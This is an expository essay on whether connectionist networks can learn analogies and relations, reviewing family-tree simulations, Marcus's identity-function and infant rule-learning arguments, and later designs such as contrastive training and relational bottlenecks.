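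Thibodeau and colleagues used a version of Rumelhart's network, which Rogers and McClelland describe as a simplification of Hinton's. They chose it partly because critics, including Opfer and Doumas, had singled it out as unable to use relations to draw inferences. Each family member has an input unit that feeds a layer of six representation units. These units and the relation units feed a second hidden layer of 16 units, which feeds the output. They trained each version for 10,000 epochs and repeated the training ten times from different random weights.

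In the first version, the Stripes' daughter owns and walks the Stripes' dog, and the Solids' daughter owns the Solids' dog. When the researchers gave the trained network the Solids' dog and the relation "walked by", the output unit for the Solids' daughter was more active than the one for the Stripes' daughter. If the network had copied its answer for the most similar dog, the unit for the Stripes' daughter would have been more active.

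The Solids' daughter might still have been the most active output because the network already linked her to the dog as its owner. To test this, Thibodeau and colleagues trained a network on the Solids alone. This time the most active output was the dog, which would mean the dog walked itself. The researchers think the network fell back on the naming facts, in which each individual's input unit leads to that individual's output unit.

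This control shows that the facts about the Solids were not enough to produce the answer. But removing the Stripes also removed every fact about walking, so the network could not learn what "walked by" meant. A better control would keep the Stripes and have their mother walk the son's dog. If the network then chose the Solids' mother, that would show its answer depended on what it had learned about the Stripes.

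The third version is the most informative because the Stripes' *son* owns and walks their dog, while the Solids' daughter still owns theirs. The table shows which output each explanation predicts.

| How the network might answer | If the Stripes' daughter owns and walks their dog | If the Stripes' son owns and walks their dog |
|---|---|---|
| It copies the answer for the most similar dog. | Stripes' daughter | Stripes' son |
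| It chooses the Solid with the same place in the family as the Stripes' dog walker. | Solids' daughter | Solids' son |
| It chooses whoever owns the dog. | Solids' daughter | Solids' daughter |
| **What the network did** | **Solids' daughter** | **Solids' daughter** |

The Solids' daughter was significantly more active than the Stripes' son, the Solids' son and the dog. Early in training, the Stripes' son had been the most active. This change resembles children's relational shift, because the network first gave the answer it had learned for the other dog and only later gave the one that fitted the relations.

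Thibodeau and colleagues call the result structured pattern completion, a term from Gentner and Arthur Markman for filling a gap in the target from its relational match to the base. Simple pattern completion relies on overall resemblance to patterns already learned. A related term, copying with substitution, describes how the Structure-Mapping Engine carried *cause* from the water description to the heat description. Here, "the Stripes' dog is walked by the son" becomes "the Solids' dog is walked by the daughter" if the two owners correspond.

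### Six more variations

The researchers then varied the third version to test other explanations. They report that the network favoured the Solids' daughter every time.

| What they changed | Explanation they were testing |
|---|---|
| They gave the Stripes a second son. | The network succeeds only if the families match exactly. |
| They replaced each individual's single input unit with a set of visible features, such as grey hair and a ponytail. | The network depends on having one unit per individual, which works like a symbol. |
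| They gave each family a separate copy of every output unit. | Shared outputs, such as "human" and "parent", line the families up. |
| They trained the network on four families, with a different member owning and walking the dog in each. | The network can manage only two families. |
| They also varied the number of children in the four families. | The network can manage several families only if they have the same members. |
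| They removed the relation "pet of" and added other possessions, such as houses and toys. | The network gives the same answer to "walked by" as to "pet of". |

The last explanation is the most serious. In the earlier versions, the network learned that the Solids' dog is the "pet of" the daughter, a fact with the same input dog and output person as the missing fact. From the Stripes, the network could learn that "walked by" leads to the same person as "pet of", and then treat the two relations as synonyms. Thibodeau and colleagues do not entirely reject this reading, but they point out that the network never receives both relations at once, so it can't link them just because they occur together.

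After "pet of" was removed, the network learned about the dog's owner only from facts with the daughter as input and the dog as output, so it could no longer answer by treating two relations as synonyms. The network still favored the Solids' daughter, but less reliably, with t values between 2.2 and 2.5, down from about 7.3 in the previous version.

The six variations also provide weaker evidence than the third version because their reported tests compare the Solids' daughter with dog walkers from *other* families. (In the four-family versions, the paper lists the Solids' son among these dog walkers, apparently by mistake for the Stripes' son.) These comparisons show that the network did not copy an answer from another family, but the Solids' mother or son might have passed the same tests. For the third version, the paper reports that the daughter beat her own brother.

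The statistics also concern average activation over ten runs. A significant difference means the result did not depend on one lucky set of starting weights, but we can't tell from it how many of the ten networks would have chosen the daughter.

### Why shared connections line the families up

Thibodeau and colleagues attribute the result to how the network learns. The starting weights are small and random, so at first the network treats all the family members almost alike. Error correction separates them only as far as the training facts require. Both families also use the same hidden units, so a weight change that improves the answers about one family affects the answers about the other.

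The network can therefore reduce its errors quickly by using one part of its patterns to tell the families apart and the rest to code the positions they share. By about 1,300 epochs in the third version, its patterns for the two families had lined up by their relations. When the network then learns something about one dog and its owner, the change carries over to the other dog and its owner. The relations change in a similar way, so "sister of" and "brother of" become more alike than "sister of" and "has".

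Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland's *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks* analyzes this process in a problem small enough to work through by hand. The network receives a letter and must produce the letters it can follow. R can follow P and D, as in "print" and "draw", while L can follow P and S, as in "play" and "slow". Likewise, the Greek letter ρ can follow π and δ, while λ can follow π and σ. The two alphabets have separate inputs and outputs but share the hidden units.

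The network first learns which alphabet goes with which, and that P follows from both R and L, but not how R differs from L. At this stage, its output for both D and S is 0.5. The table shows what happens next when the input is R. The last column is the sum of the squared differences from the target.

| Stage | P | D | S | π | δ | σ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
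| The network tells the alphabets apart | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| It starts to tell R from L, and ρ from λ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.34 |

Suppose a hidden unit happens to be more active for R than for L, and for ρ than for λ. By the delta rule, training on R and L strengthens the unit's connection to D and weakens its connection to S. Training on ρ and λ does the same for δ and σ. The unit now separates the letters in both alphabets. R also slightly changes the Greek outputs, which adds 0.02 to the squared error, but the improvement in D and S reduces it by 0.18.

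A linear network, whose outputs are just weighted sums, eventually has to undo this sharing because the correct Greek outputs for R are exactly 0. Lampinen and colleagues' other network turns negative outputs into 0, so it can keep the sharing. It can produce 1, 1, 0 for the Latin letters and 0, 0, −1 for the Greek ones, and the −1 becomes 0. This network needs only two hidden units to solve the problem, whereas a linear network needs three. Even with four hidden units, when it didn't need to share anything, it still did so in about three quarters of the runs.

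The learning procedure therefore makes shared structure more likely but does not guarantee it. It also does not determine which letters correspond. The network paired R with ρ in some runs and with λ in others, because both pairings preserve the pattern equally well.

Lampinen and colleagues also retrained a version of Hinton's network with separate inputs for the English and Italian relationship words, such as "uncle" and "zio". All 100 networks developed some significant overlap between counterparts. But the overlap was just as common for a mirror-image correspondence, which flips one family tree from left to right and swaps the sexes. The researchers looked for overlap in the networks' weights and did not test whether it let a network fill in a missing fact.

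*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also found that alignment depends on the conditions of training. The study trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on two sets of invented entities with identical relations. It also taught them most of the correspondences between the sets and tested them on the rest. The networks usually memorised the training facts first, then learned to chain two facts together, and only later produced the missing correspondences.

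Some networks never reached the last stage. None did when there were only 100 different relations, or when the researchers held back 90 per cent of the correspondences. With 1,000 relations, some networks gained the ability and then lost it. Networks with a width (the number of values used to represent each item) of 64 almost never succeeded. Widths of 128 and 256 made success more likely, but a width of 512 made the task harder again.

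### Learning a new fact faster

Thibodeau and colleagues also tried to answer the complaint that neural networks learn too slowly to be models of people. They trained a network on the Solids for 5,000 epochs, leaving out who walked the dog, then added the fact that the daughter did. The daughter's output unit reached an activation of 0.5 after an average of 78 more epochs, compared with about 1,318 when the fact was in the training set from the start.

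The comparison shows that a network learns a fact faster once it has learned other facts about the people involved. However, the first network had already trained for 5,000 epochs, while the second had to learn everything else about the family at the same time. More importantly, neither network had learned about a second family, so an analogy between families can't explain why the first network needed over 1,200 fewer epochs to learn the fact.

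Their final simulation is closer to what is needed. The researchers trained a network on both families without any facts about dog walking, then added only the fact that the Stripes' daughter walks their dog. They report that the network's answer about the Solids also changed. (They give the increase for the output unit of the Solids' dog, but probably meant the daughter.) The change must have come from the new fact or from further training on the old ones. Giving a matching network the same extra training without the new fact would have distinguished these two causes.

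### Turning relations into features

In all these networks, hidden units come to represent a person's place in a set of relations as a feature of that person. Colin and Alfonso get similar patterns because they occupy the same place in their families. The network can then answer questions about them by similarity alone, just as an earlier network generalised from Clyde to Elmer.

Blank (1997) argues in *Learning to See Analogies* that analogy should be a natural by-product of perceiving that two things are similar, and that a model of analogy should have a lot in common with models of recognition and categorisation. Blank also rejects the usual assumption that objects, attributes and relations are quite different kinds of thing, under which five objects arranged in a circle could never match a single circular object.

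In one of Blank's puzzles, someone points to a black square in one scene and asks for the "same" object in another, which contains a black square, a black circle and a white circle. The puzzle is a cross-mapping because the black square is the obvious answer, but the white circle is the only object of its colour in its scene, as the first square was. If we describe each object by whether it is the odd one out in colour, however, the problem becomes a simple comparison of features, since the first square and the white circle have that feature and the second square does not.

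Blank's program, Analogator, is a neural network that learns to solve such puzzles from examples with answers. It learns to divide a scene into a figure, the part someone has pointed to, and a ground, which is everything else. It then uses how it divided the first scene as context for dividing the second. Blank trained it on arrangements of shapes, on the parts of differently drawn letters, and on family trees based on Hinton's. After training, it could solve some new problems of the same kinds.

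Recasting relations as features is legitimate, but it doesn't make them surface features. The system has to compare an object with the others to tell that it is the odd one out, so the recasting moves the relational work from matching to describing the scene. The critics of SME thought most of the difficulty lay in that description. Hinton's network learned to do this work without being told which features mattered, although it received its facts with the people and relationships already separated.

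Analogator is weaker evidence that analogy arises by itself, because it was trained on solved analogies. The networks that learned about the two families were given only ordinary facts about each family, with no indication that the Stripes were a guide to the Solids.

### The dilemma for defenders of special machinery

Thibodeau and colleagues argue that their results leave two options. If the network draws analogies, analogy does not require symbols or a separate mapping process. If it does not, researchers cannot treat filling a gap from matching relations as a sign of analogy, and many studies of children used tasks with a similar structure. They prefer the first option and think the network maps approximately, so "mapping" is a good description at Marr's computational level even though no part of the network is dedicated to it.

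The third version of the experiment, which is their best evidence that the network uses relations, also casts doubt on this description. Apart from dog walking, each family has 12 facts about how its members are related and who owns the dog. Pairing son with son and daughter with daughter preserves 10 of them, all but the two about ownership. Pairing the Stripes' son with the Solids' daughter, and the Stripes' daughter with the Solids' son, preserves only 6.

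| Facts | Number in each family | Preserved if son is paired with son | Preserved if son is paired with daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent of | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Son of, daughter of | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Brother of, sister of | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pet of, owner of | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **12** | **10** | **6** |

A program that looked for the largest match between the families would therefore pair the two sons and infer that the Solids' son walks the dog. The network instead inferred that the daughter does. It seems to have used the narrower regularity that whoever owns the dog walks it. A mapping program could reach the same answer if it were instructed to concentrate on facts about the dog, but the network received no such instruction.

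The regularity is still a relation, and the network applied it to a person who had not appeared in any fact about walking. That counts as a small relational transfer under the relational definition. But it is poor evidence of a mapping between families, because a mapping should support many inferences and each version tested just one. The researchers could have left out several unrelated facts about the Solids. A network that had worked out which family members corresponded should fill in all of these facts consistently, while a network that had learned only about owners and dogs should get only one right.

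Defenders of special machinery could accept the second option without giving up much. As with the picture task, passing would no longer show that children can map, but they might still be doing so. However, defenders could no longer use structured pattern completion to separate analogy from what connectionist models do, as Gentner and Markman had, because here a connectionist model does something very like it. They would have to name a harder task, preferably before anyone has tested a network on it. Otherwise they could respond to every success by adding a requirement, until the claim that analogy needs special machinery was true by definition.

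Thibodeau and colleagues suggest several such tasks when they list what their network cannot do. For example, it cannot represent relations between whole facts. Suppose John loves Mary, Mary loves Bill, and John is jealous of Bill. If Sally loves Fred and Fred loves Tina, most people can infer that Sally is jealous of Tina. The inference depends on how two facts are connected, but the network receives only one person and one relation at a time. Thibodeau and colleagues expect that a recurrent network, which can take in a series of inputs, could learn this. Puebla, Martin and Doumas (2021) are less optimistic. In *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models*, they tested whether an established connectionist model of text comprehension could handle relational structure and, judging by the title, found limits.

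The network also has only one learned pattern for each item, such as a particular dog, and no process for reinterpreting that pattern to suit a comparison. People, by contrast, can compare the same dog with a child in one conversation, because both need looking after, and with a burglar alarm in the next, because both make a noise when a stranger arrives.

The network also does not have to decide which inference to draw, because the question already contains the relation "walked by". Thibodeau and colleagues compare this to giving people a hint, so the network should be compared with people who were given one.

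The last limit is that the network learns slowly. In most versions, it took 2,000 to 3,000 epochs to give the right answer reliably, whereas a person can read about two families once and answer immediately. Thibodeau and colleagues reply that an epoch is not the same as one experience, since the brain may replay a single event many times. They also accept the theory that the brain has both a fast and a slow learning system, and present their network as a model of only the slow one.

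They conclude that there may be more than one kind of analogy, with some arising from slow learning and others requiring working memory and deliberate control. Lampinen and colleagues make a similar distinction to explain why psychologists disagree about how common analogical transfer is. People often fail to apply a story they have just read to a new problem. But in experiments by Samuel Day and Robert Goldstone, people who had spent time interacting with one system applied what they had learned to another with the same structure, sometimes without noticing the similarity.

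On this view, the family networks are models of the second kind of transfer. A later paper, *A connectionist account of the relational shift and context sensitivity* (Thibodeau, Blonder and Flusberg, 2020), reports that a similar network learned to rely on appearance in some contexts and relations in others, depending on which gave better predictions. But these networks learn about both situations gradually, with every family member present throughout training, so they do not show that a network could apply what it has learned to a family it has just encountered.

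## Testing with items never met in training

Someone who has noticed that the owner of the Stripes' dog also walks it can apply the idea to a new family and infer that the Dots' grandmother, if she owns a dog, probably walks it. Most versions of Thibodeau and colleagues' network could not take this question as input, because they have no input unit for the Dots' grandmother, and a unit added after training would have untrained connections. Some researchers therefore set a stricter criterion, under which a system has learned a relation only if it can apply that relation to objects that share no features with those in its training. A system that passes cannot be relying on a resemblance between new objects and old ones.

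The psychologist Gary Marcus made this idea precise in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), which treats each input as a list of on-off features. A new item lies inside the training space if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new. It lies outside if at least one value never occurred, even if it shares other features with the training items. Hinton's test questions about the two families were all inside, because the people in them had appeared in other training facts. A question about a new person would be outside. People who hear that Abel is Cain's sibling can infer that Cain is Abel's sibling, but Marcus argues that Hinton's network could do this only for people it had been heavily trained on.

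### Copying even and odd numbers

Marcus's main example is the identity function, whose output is the same as its input. A network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which end in 0. The test is whether it can copy odd numbers, which end in 1.

A four-digit version is small enough to work through. Four input units connect directly to four output units, all 16 weights start at 0, and the network learns by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1. When the network receives 1010, it outputs 0000, so the four errors are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Three of the weight changes (learning rate × error × input activation) are:

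- input 1 to output 1: 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1
- input 4 to output 1: 0.1 × 1 × 0 = 0
- input 1 to output 4: 0.1 × 0 × 1 = 0

The weights from input 4 cannot change because that unit is off, and the weights into output 4 do not change because its answer is already correct. This is true for all eight even numbers. After many passes through them, the weights settle at these values.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
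|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given 1111, the network outputs 1110. To copy the last digit, it would need a weight of 1 in the bottom right corner, but training never changed that weight. If the weights had started at random values, the bottom row would still hold those values, and success on odd numbers would depend on luck.

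Adding a hidden layer does not help, because the weights from the last input into the hidden layer still never change and the last output learns only to stay off. Marcus trained networks with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs on the even numbers. When given a string of 1s, they output a string that ended in 0. They still failed on odd numbers when he varied the learning rate and the number of hidden units and layers.

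The network's answer is reasonable, since the last digit was 0 in every example it had. But people copy the 1, at least in Marcus's informal tests. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, suggest that this is because people can see that the columns all contain the same two digits and that each input column has a matching output column. People would probably find the task much harder if every column used its own pair of arbitrary symbols and the output columns were shuffled, which is how the task always appears to an ordinary network.

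Marcus also tested whether the network just needed more experience with the last digit. He trained it to copy all the ten-digit numbers, and then to reverse the even ones. It did not extend reversal to the odd numbers, although copying had already trained it on their last digit. People seem to make this kind of transfer easily. Given that W X H becomes H X W and H K X becomes X K H, they will say that S O C becomes C O S.

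The argument depends on how the network codes its input. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, points out that if a single unit represents a whole number by its level of activation, one connection with a weight of 1 can copy any number. This is why the small network that completed "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" generalised so widely. Marcus regards a unit like this as a variable, a placeholder that can take any value, so he does not count such networks against his claim that networks need variables, or something equivalent, to generalise as people do.

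### Infants and three-syllable sentences

In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999) looked for the same ability in infants too young to have been taught any rules. For two minutes, each infant heard three-syllable sentences that all followed one pattern, either ABA (*ga ti ga*) or ABB (*ga ti ti*). The 12 test sentences contained only new syllables, as in *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*, and half of them followed the pattern the infant had not heard. The researchers measured how long the infants looked at a flashing light beside the loudspeaker.

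In one of the three experiments, Marcus and colleagues found that 15 of 16 infants preferred the sentences with the unfamiliar pattern. If each infant had been equally likely to prefer either kind, at least 15 would prefer the unfamiliar pattern in about one of every 4,000 experiments. An infant could tell ABA from ABB just by noticing whether a syllable was immediately repeated, so another experiment compared AAB with ABB, which both contain a repetition. The researchers also chose some syllables so that coding them by their sounds would not help a network. For example, all the training consonants were voiced (like *b*, not *p*), while the test sentences mixed voiced and unvoiced ones.

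Later results are mixed. *ManyBabies 3* (2025), a study of the same ability across many laboratories, refers to dozens of successful replications and extensions. But *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* describes a close replication in which 96 infants in four laboratories heard the original recordings and showed no difference in looking time. It also discusses a meta-analysis by Rabagliati and colleagues, who found that the effect depends on the type of stimulus. *Brief Report*, which covers 86 of the ManyBabies 3 infants tested twice, six months apart, reports no evidence of rule learning. It is uncertain, then, how reliably infants do this, but adults can tell that *wo fe wo* has the same pattern as *ga ti ga*, so a model of adult reasoning still has to explain the ability.

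### The connectionist replies

Marcus first tried the task on Jeffrey Elman's simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word. The network failed because each new syllable had its own untrained unit. Within a year, other researchers had published at least nine models of the infant results. The table lists five of them with Marcus's assessments.

| Model | How it works | Marcus's assessment |
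|---|---|---|
| Altmann and Dienes | An extra hidden layer keeps what it learned from the old syllables while the network learns to code the new ones. | It learns sentences with the familiar pattern faster, but also expects a familiar last syllable in last place. In a follow-up, infants did not. |
| Seidenberg and Elman | An outside teacher tells the network whether two syllables are the same. | The teacher is applying the rule. |
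| Shultz | One unit stands for each position in the sentence, and each syllable is a number, such as 1 for *ga* and 3 for *li*. | Each unit is a variable. |
| Shastri and Chang | Units for positions and sounds fire together, much as in LISA. | It openly builds variables out of simple units. |
| Dominey and Ramus | A short-term memory compares each syllable with earlier ones. | A version without the comparison failed. |

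Marcus concludes that the successful models all contain an operation that applies to every possible syllable. However, he was judging his critics' work, and he interprets "operation over variables" broadly. A device that detects whether two sounds are the same is much simpler than the system of algebraic rules he attributes to infants. Still, Dominey and Ramus's comparison is good evidence that the learner has to compare syllables with one another, and that learning which particular syllables follow which is not enough.

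### AA goes with BB

Researchers can test animals in a similar way, without using language. In relational match-to-sample, an animal sees a sample pair such as AA and chooses between BB and CD. BB is correct because, like AA, it contains two identical items. If the sample is EF, the correct choice is CD. The sample and the choices have no items in common, so the animal cannot succeed by matching individual items. It has to judge whether two relations are the same, and that sameness is itself a higher-order relation.

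*Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) summarises the evidence. In early studies, only great apes that had learned a good deal of language or received special training passed. The psychologist David Premack suggested in 1983 that language might make this kind of abstraction possible. In a 1997 study by Thompson, Oden and Boysen, chimpanzees that had first learned to judge single pairs as same or different passed, while untrained chimpanzees failed. Later studies found that baboons and crows could also apply same and different to new items. In a 2015 study by Smirnova and colleagues, the crows managed relational matching after training on simpler matching tasks.

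The baboons and crows count against the idea that language is necessary. However, animals usually need hundreds or thousands of trials, sometimes tens of thousands, and even then they make mistakes. They also do better on new items if the training items were more varied. Geiger and colleagues think this looks more like a neural network learning gradually than like an animal having or lacking a symbol for "same". Human development is also hard to divide that simply, because preschool children struggle with some of these tasks while infants pass others.

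An animal could also pass this task without using higher-order relations. AA and BB both look uniform, while CD looks varied, so the animal could match pairs by how much variety they contain. It would still ignore what the objects are, but it would treat sameness as a visible property of the whole pair.

### Learning equality from random codes

Geiger and colleagues agree with Marcus that a network cannot learn about an on-off feature that is never on during training, but they argue that this problem comes from how the inputs are coded. In their experiments, each object is coded as a list of random numbers, so every object activates every input unit to some degree and all the units get trained. No object appears in both training and testing.

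A network can use subtraction to recognise whether two such codes are equal. Suppose two objects have the codes (0.3, −0.5) and (0.7, 0.1). Four hidden units calculate the differences in both directions, which are −0.4, −0.6, 0.4 and 0.6. Each unit turns a negative result into 0, which leaves 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.6, with a total of 1.0. If both objects have the same code, the total is 0, whatever the code is. An exemplar model also adds up differences, but it compares a new item with stored ones, whereas this network compares the two objects in its input with each other.

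Geiger and colleagues worked out this solution by hand, then tested whether networks could learn to solve the problem from examples. In the table, "pre-training" means that the network first learned to sort the objects by a few arbitrary properties, which gave the objects' codes some structure.

| Task | Design | Training examples needed | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two objects the same? | One hidden layer of 100 units | Over 1,000 for nearly perfect answers, and fewer with pre-training | Labels of "same" and "different" |
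| Continue a sequence as ABA | A recurrent network that saw only correct sequences | Tens of thousands, with no benefit from pre-training | An output in the form of a code, which they matched to the nearest object |
| Do two pairs have the same relation? | Two hidden layers | Over 20,000, or over 10,000 with pre-training | Labels for the pairs of pairs |
| The same task, reusing the network that had learned equality | One copy for each pair and one to compare the results | None to do better than chance, and fewer than 2,000 for nearly perfect answers | The arrangement of the three copies |

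In the last result, as with the chimpanzees, training on single pairs made it much easier to match relations between pairs. The hardest task for the reused network was also to recognise that two pairs of *different* objects matched, which agrees with the general pattern in behavioural studies. But the researchers connected the three copies by hand, and acknowledge that a full theory would have to explain how a learner discovers this arrangement. The ABA network also needed far more examples than an infant could hear in two minutes.

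Whether these networks meet the strict criterion depends on what counts as new. The test objects never appeared in training, but their codes used the same kinds of numbers as the training objects' codes, in units that had all been trained. Random coding avoids Marcus's problem by putting every new object inside the training space. It also makes sameness unusually clear-cut, because the same object always has the same code. Two photographs of one dog would have different codes, so a network would have to learn which differences to ignore.

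### Sharing weights between old and new items

Mitchell and Bowers kept the on-off features, so their test items still contained features that had never been on in training. They changed the network's connections by using convolution, a standard technique in image recognition that applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A network that has learned to detect a dog's ear in one corner of a picture can then detect it in any other corner.

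In the copying task, networks were trained on the 16 even five-digit binary numbers and tested on the 16 odd ones. Over 100 random starts, an ordinary network copied an average of 12 per cent of the odd numbers correctly, presumably because of lucky starting weights. The convolutional network copied all of them because it used the same weights for every column, so training on the other columns also set the weights for the last one.

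For the infants' task, the network describes each word by the positions it occupies in the sentence, so *wo* in *wo fe wo* has the pattern 1 0 1. It shares weights across words by applying the same two filters to each one, and it keeps each filter's highest score. In an idealised version, the ABA filter adds the first and third numbers, and the ABB filter adds the second and third.

| Sentence | Pattern for *wo* | Pattern for *fe* | Highest ABA score | Highest ABB score |
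|---|---|---|---|---|
| *wo fe wo* | 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 2 | 1 |
| *wo fe fe* | 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 | 1 | 2 |

The convolutional network's filters do not depend on which word they process, so swapping one word for another cannot change the answer as long as the pattern stays the same. Mitchell and Bowers call this a symmetry under substitution. They trained the convolutional network and a similar network without shared weights on 32 sentences, then tested both on four sentences made of new words. The convolutional network got all four right, while the other scored 45 per cent, about the same as guessing.

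These results refute the claim that neural networks can generalise only where features overlap. However, the network did not learn that words are interchangeable, because the researchers built this into the wiring. The wiring also limits what the network can learn. The kind of convolutional layer that copies digits must treat every position alike. It therefore cannot reverse a five-digit number, which requires moving the first digit four places to the right and leaving the middle digit where it is. People can learn both copying and reversal from a few examples.

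### Choosing the wrong answers

In *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*, Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019) used an ordinary network but changed its training questions. Each question begins with three pictures that show a relation, such as a steady increase in the number of shapes. The network then has to choose which of four answers completes a second sequence with the same relation in a different domain, such as lines that get steadily darker. There are four relations and seven domains, and the researchers generated 600,000 training questions.

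In normal training, the three wrong answers had random values from the right domain. In contrastive training, each wrong answer completed the second sequence according to a different relation, so only the first sequence could show which answer was correct. The table gives scores on questions with these harder wrong answers, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

| What was new in the test | Normal training | Contrastive training |
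|---|---|---|
| The pairing of two familiar domains | 58% | 83% |
| One of the domains | about 60% | about 80% |
| Values between those in training | 45% | 93% |

Hill and colleagues then removed the first sequence. After long training with random wrong answers, a network given only the second sequence and the four answers still scored 97 per cent. It could pick the one answer that completed any relation at all, without using the analogy. Under contrastive training, the same kind of network scored 32 per cent. Hiding the base is an easy control for any test of analogy, and a system that still scores well without the base has not used it.

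The advantage held for all four types of network compared, so it did not depend on a special architecture. However, someone who writes contrastive questions has to know the relations. On a similar task with lists of numbers, the score was 89 per cent with hand-made contrasts, 62 per cent when a second network learned to invent confusing wrong answers, and 25 per cent with random wrong answers. The networks also fell short of the strict criterion in one respect, because the new domains were line type and shape colour, and a network that has learned about line colour already has some of what it needs to deal with shape colour.

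### Passing on only the relations

Another group of designs prevents a network from using the objects' features to choose an answer. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) reviews these designs and defines a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that passes only relations from perception to reasoning.

The simplest design is CoRelNet. One part of the network turns each picture into a list of numbers. The network then compares every pair of pictures with an inner product, which multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results. If a dog has the code (1, 0) and a cat has (0, 1), comparing a dog with a dog gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and comparing a dog with a cat gives 0. The sequence dog, cat, dog produces this grid:

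```
        dog  cat  dog
dog      1    0    1
cat      0    1    0
dog      1    0    1
```

The sequence plane, car, plane produces the same grid if the codes for planes and cars are as distinct as those for dogs and cats. The rest of the network receives only the grid, so anything it learns about one sequence applies to the other.

An earlier design, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, processes what objects look like separately from the roles they play, and links the two through a memory. When a new object resembles one in the memory, the network retrieves the role that went with the earlier object, but the reasoning part never receives the object's appearance. In one test, the researchers withheld 95 of 100 objects from training, then tested several networks on identity patterns such as ABA made only from the withheld objects. Only this network generalised well, although the others,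 which included a transformer and several networks with memories, did well when training had included all the objects.

An inner product gives the same result in either order, which suits "same as" but not "larger than". A third design, the Abstractor, gives each object two codes, one for each side of the comparison, so it can represent relations with a direction. It learned faster than a transformer to sort objects by size. A designer can represent higher-order relations by feeding the output of one bottleneck into another.

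The separation of roles from appearance may also help explain how children learn to count. Children master "one", "two", "three" and "four" slowly, then extend counting to higher numbers quite suddenly. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network did the same, because it learned to stop when the count matched the target, whatever the target was. A transformer took about the same time to learn each new number, and another recurrent network took longer with each one.

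Webb and colleagues acknowledge that a strict bottleneck does not fit people, whose reasoning is affected by a problem's content as well as its structure. A child who picks the look-alike in a cross-mapped problem shows this influence. Webb and colleagues suggest a less strict bottleneck that lets some of the objects' features through.

### Who supplied the answer

A critic could object that the researchers supplied the hard part every time, through the coding, the wiring or the questions. Marcus raised this objection in advance, arguing that if a network generalises only because someone chose its input codes carefully, the choice of codes explains the success. Geiger and colleagues reply that people also come to a test with senses shaped by evolution and years of experience, so a pre-trained network may be a fairer comparison than an untrained one.

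The reply is right that a learner needs some built-in structure, and Marcus could hardly disagree, because he thinks the necessary machinery is innate. But this doesn't justify any particular structure, and some are much more specific than others. Wiring that makes copying easy and reversal impossible nearly supplies the answer. A general ability to compare any two objects is a more plausible product of evolution, since an animal could use it to recognise food, places and companions. The bottleneck designs have also handled several tasks with similar machinery, including identity patterns, sorting and counting. These tasks all depend on sameness or order, though, so they don't show that the approach would work for relations such as owning or causing.

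It also matters whether the designers had the test in mind. Convolution predates Marcus's copying problem by almost two decades, so nobody invented it to solve that problem. But Mitchell and Bowers decided, by analysing the task, that words should share weights as positions in an image do. Critics of SME made a similar complaint about its hand-written descriptions. Pre-training is easier to defend when the earlier task is one a learner would plausibly meet anyway, such as telling whether two things are the same.

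Marcus's inference that a system that generalises widely uses variables is weaker than his point about untrained weights. Mitchell and Bowers describe a rule with variables and a set of shared weights as two ways to keep the answer from depending on which word fills a place. Passing the strict test is therefore good evidence that a system meets the relational definition, within the range of relations tested, but it does not show whether the system meets the mechanistic one. Researchers have since looked for symbol-like mechanisms directly, inside trained language models.

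This test is harder to apply to the language models of 2025 and 2026, because their training text contains almost every word and symbol a researcher could type. Even for Minegishi and colleagues' small transformers, all the invented entities appeared in the training data. Researchers testing large language models more often use familiar symbols but change the relations between them, for example by asking for letter-string analogies in a reordered alphabet.

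## Telling stored examples from rules

A system can judge new cases by comparing them with remembered ones or by applying a rule, and either method can use relations or appearances. To judge which animal is in danger, a program could apply a rule about appearance (mice are in danger) or about a relation (if X chases Y, Y is in danger). It could instead find the most similar chase in its memory, measuring similarity by what the animals look like or by who is chasing whom. Evidence that a system relies on stored examples therefore doesn't show that it compares relations. People often confuse using remembered examples with matching relations because "analogy" can mean either.

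### What makes something a rule

In *Similarity and rules*, Hahn and Chater (1998) distinguish stored examples from rules by how a system matches a new item with what it has stored. Suppose the new item is large, brown and furry, barks and has teeth. A program could store the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog". The item must satisfy this condition exactly, and the rest of its description is irrelevant. Or the program could store a description of a particular dog that was small, black and furry, barked and had teeth. This description is as detailed as the new one, and a partial match is enough. There are four possible cases, because the match can be exact or partial and the stored description can be either less detailed than the new one or equally detailed.

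| | Stored item is less detailed than the new one | Stored item is equally detailed |
|---|---|---|
| **Match must be exact** | A rule | A bare memory, which recognises only exact repeats |
| **Match can be partial** | A prototype that lists typical features, of which a member needs only enough | An exemplar model |

Abstract knowledge can serve as a rule or as an example. Someone who knows that monkeys like bananas can apply this as a rule to a monkey they have just met. They can also use it as an example, and guess that gorillas like bananas because gorillas resemble monkeys. So finding abstract knowledge in a system does not show that the system uses rules.

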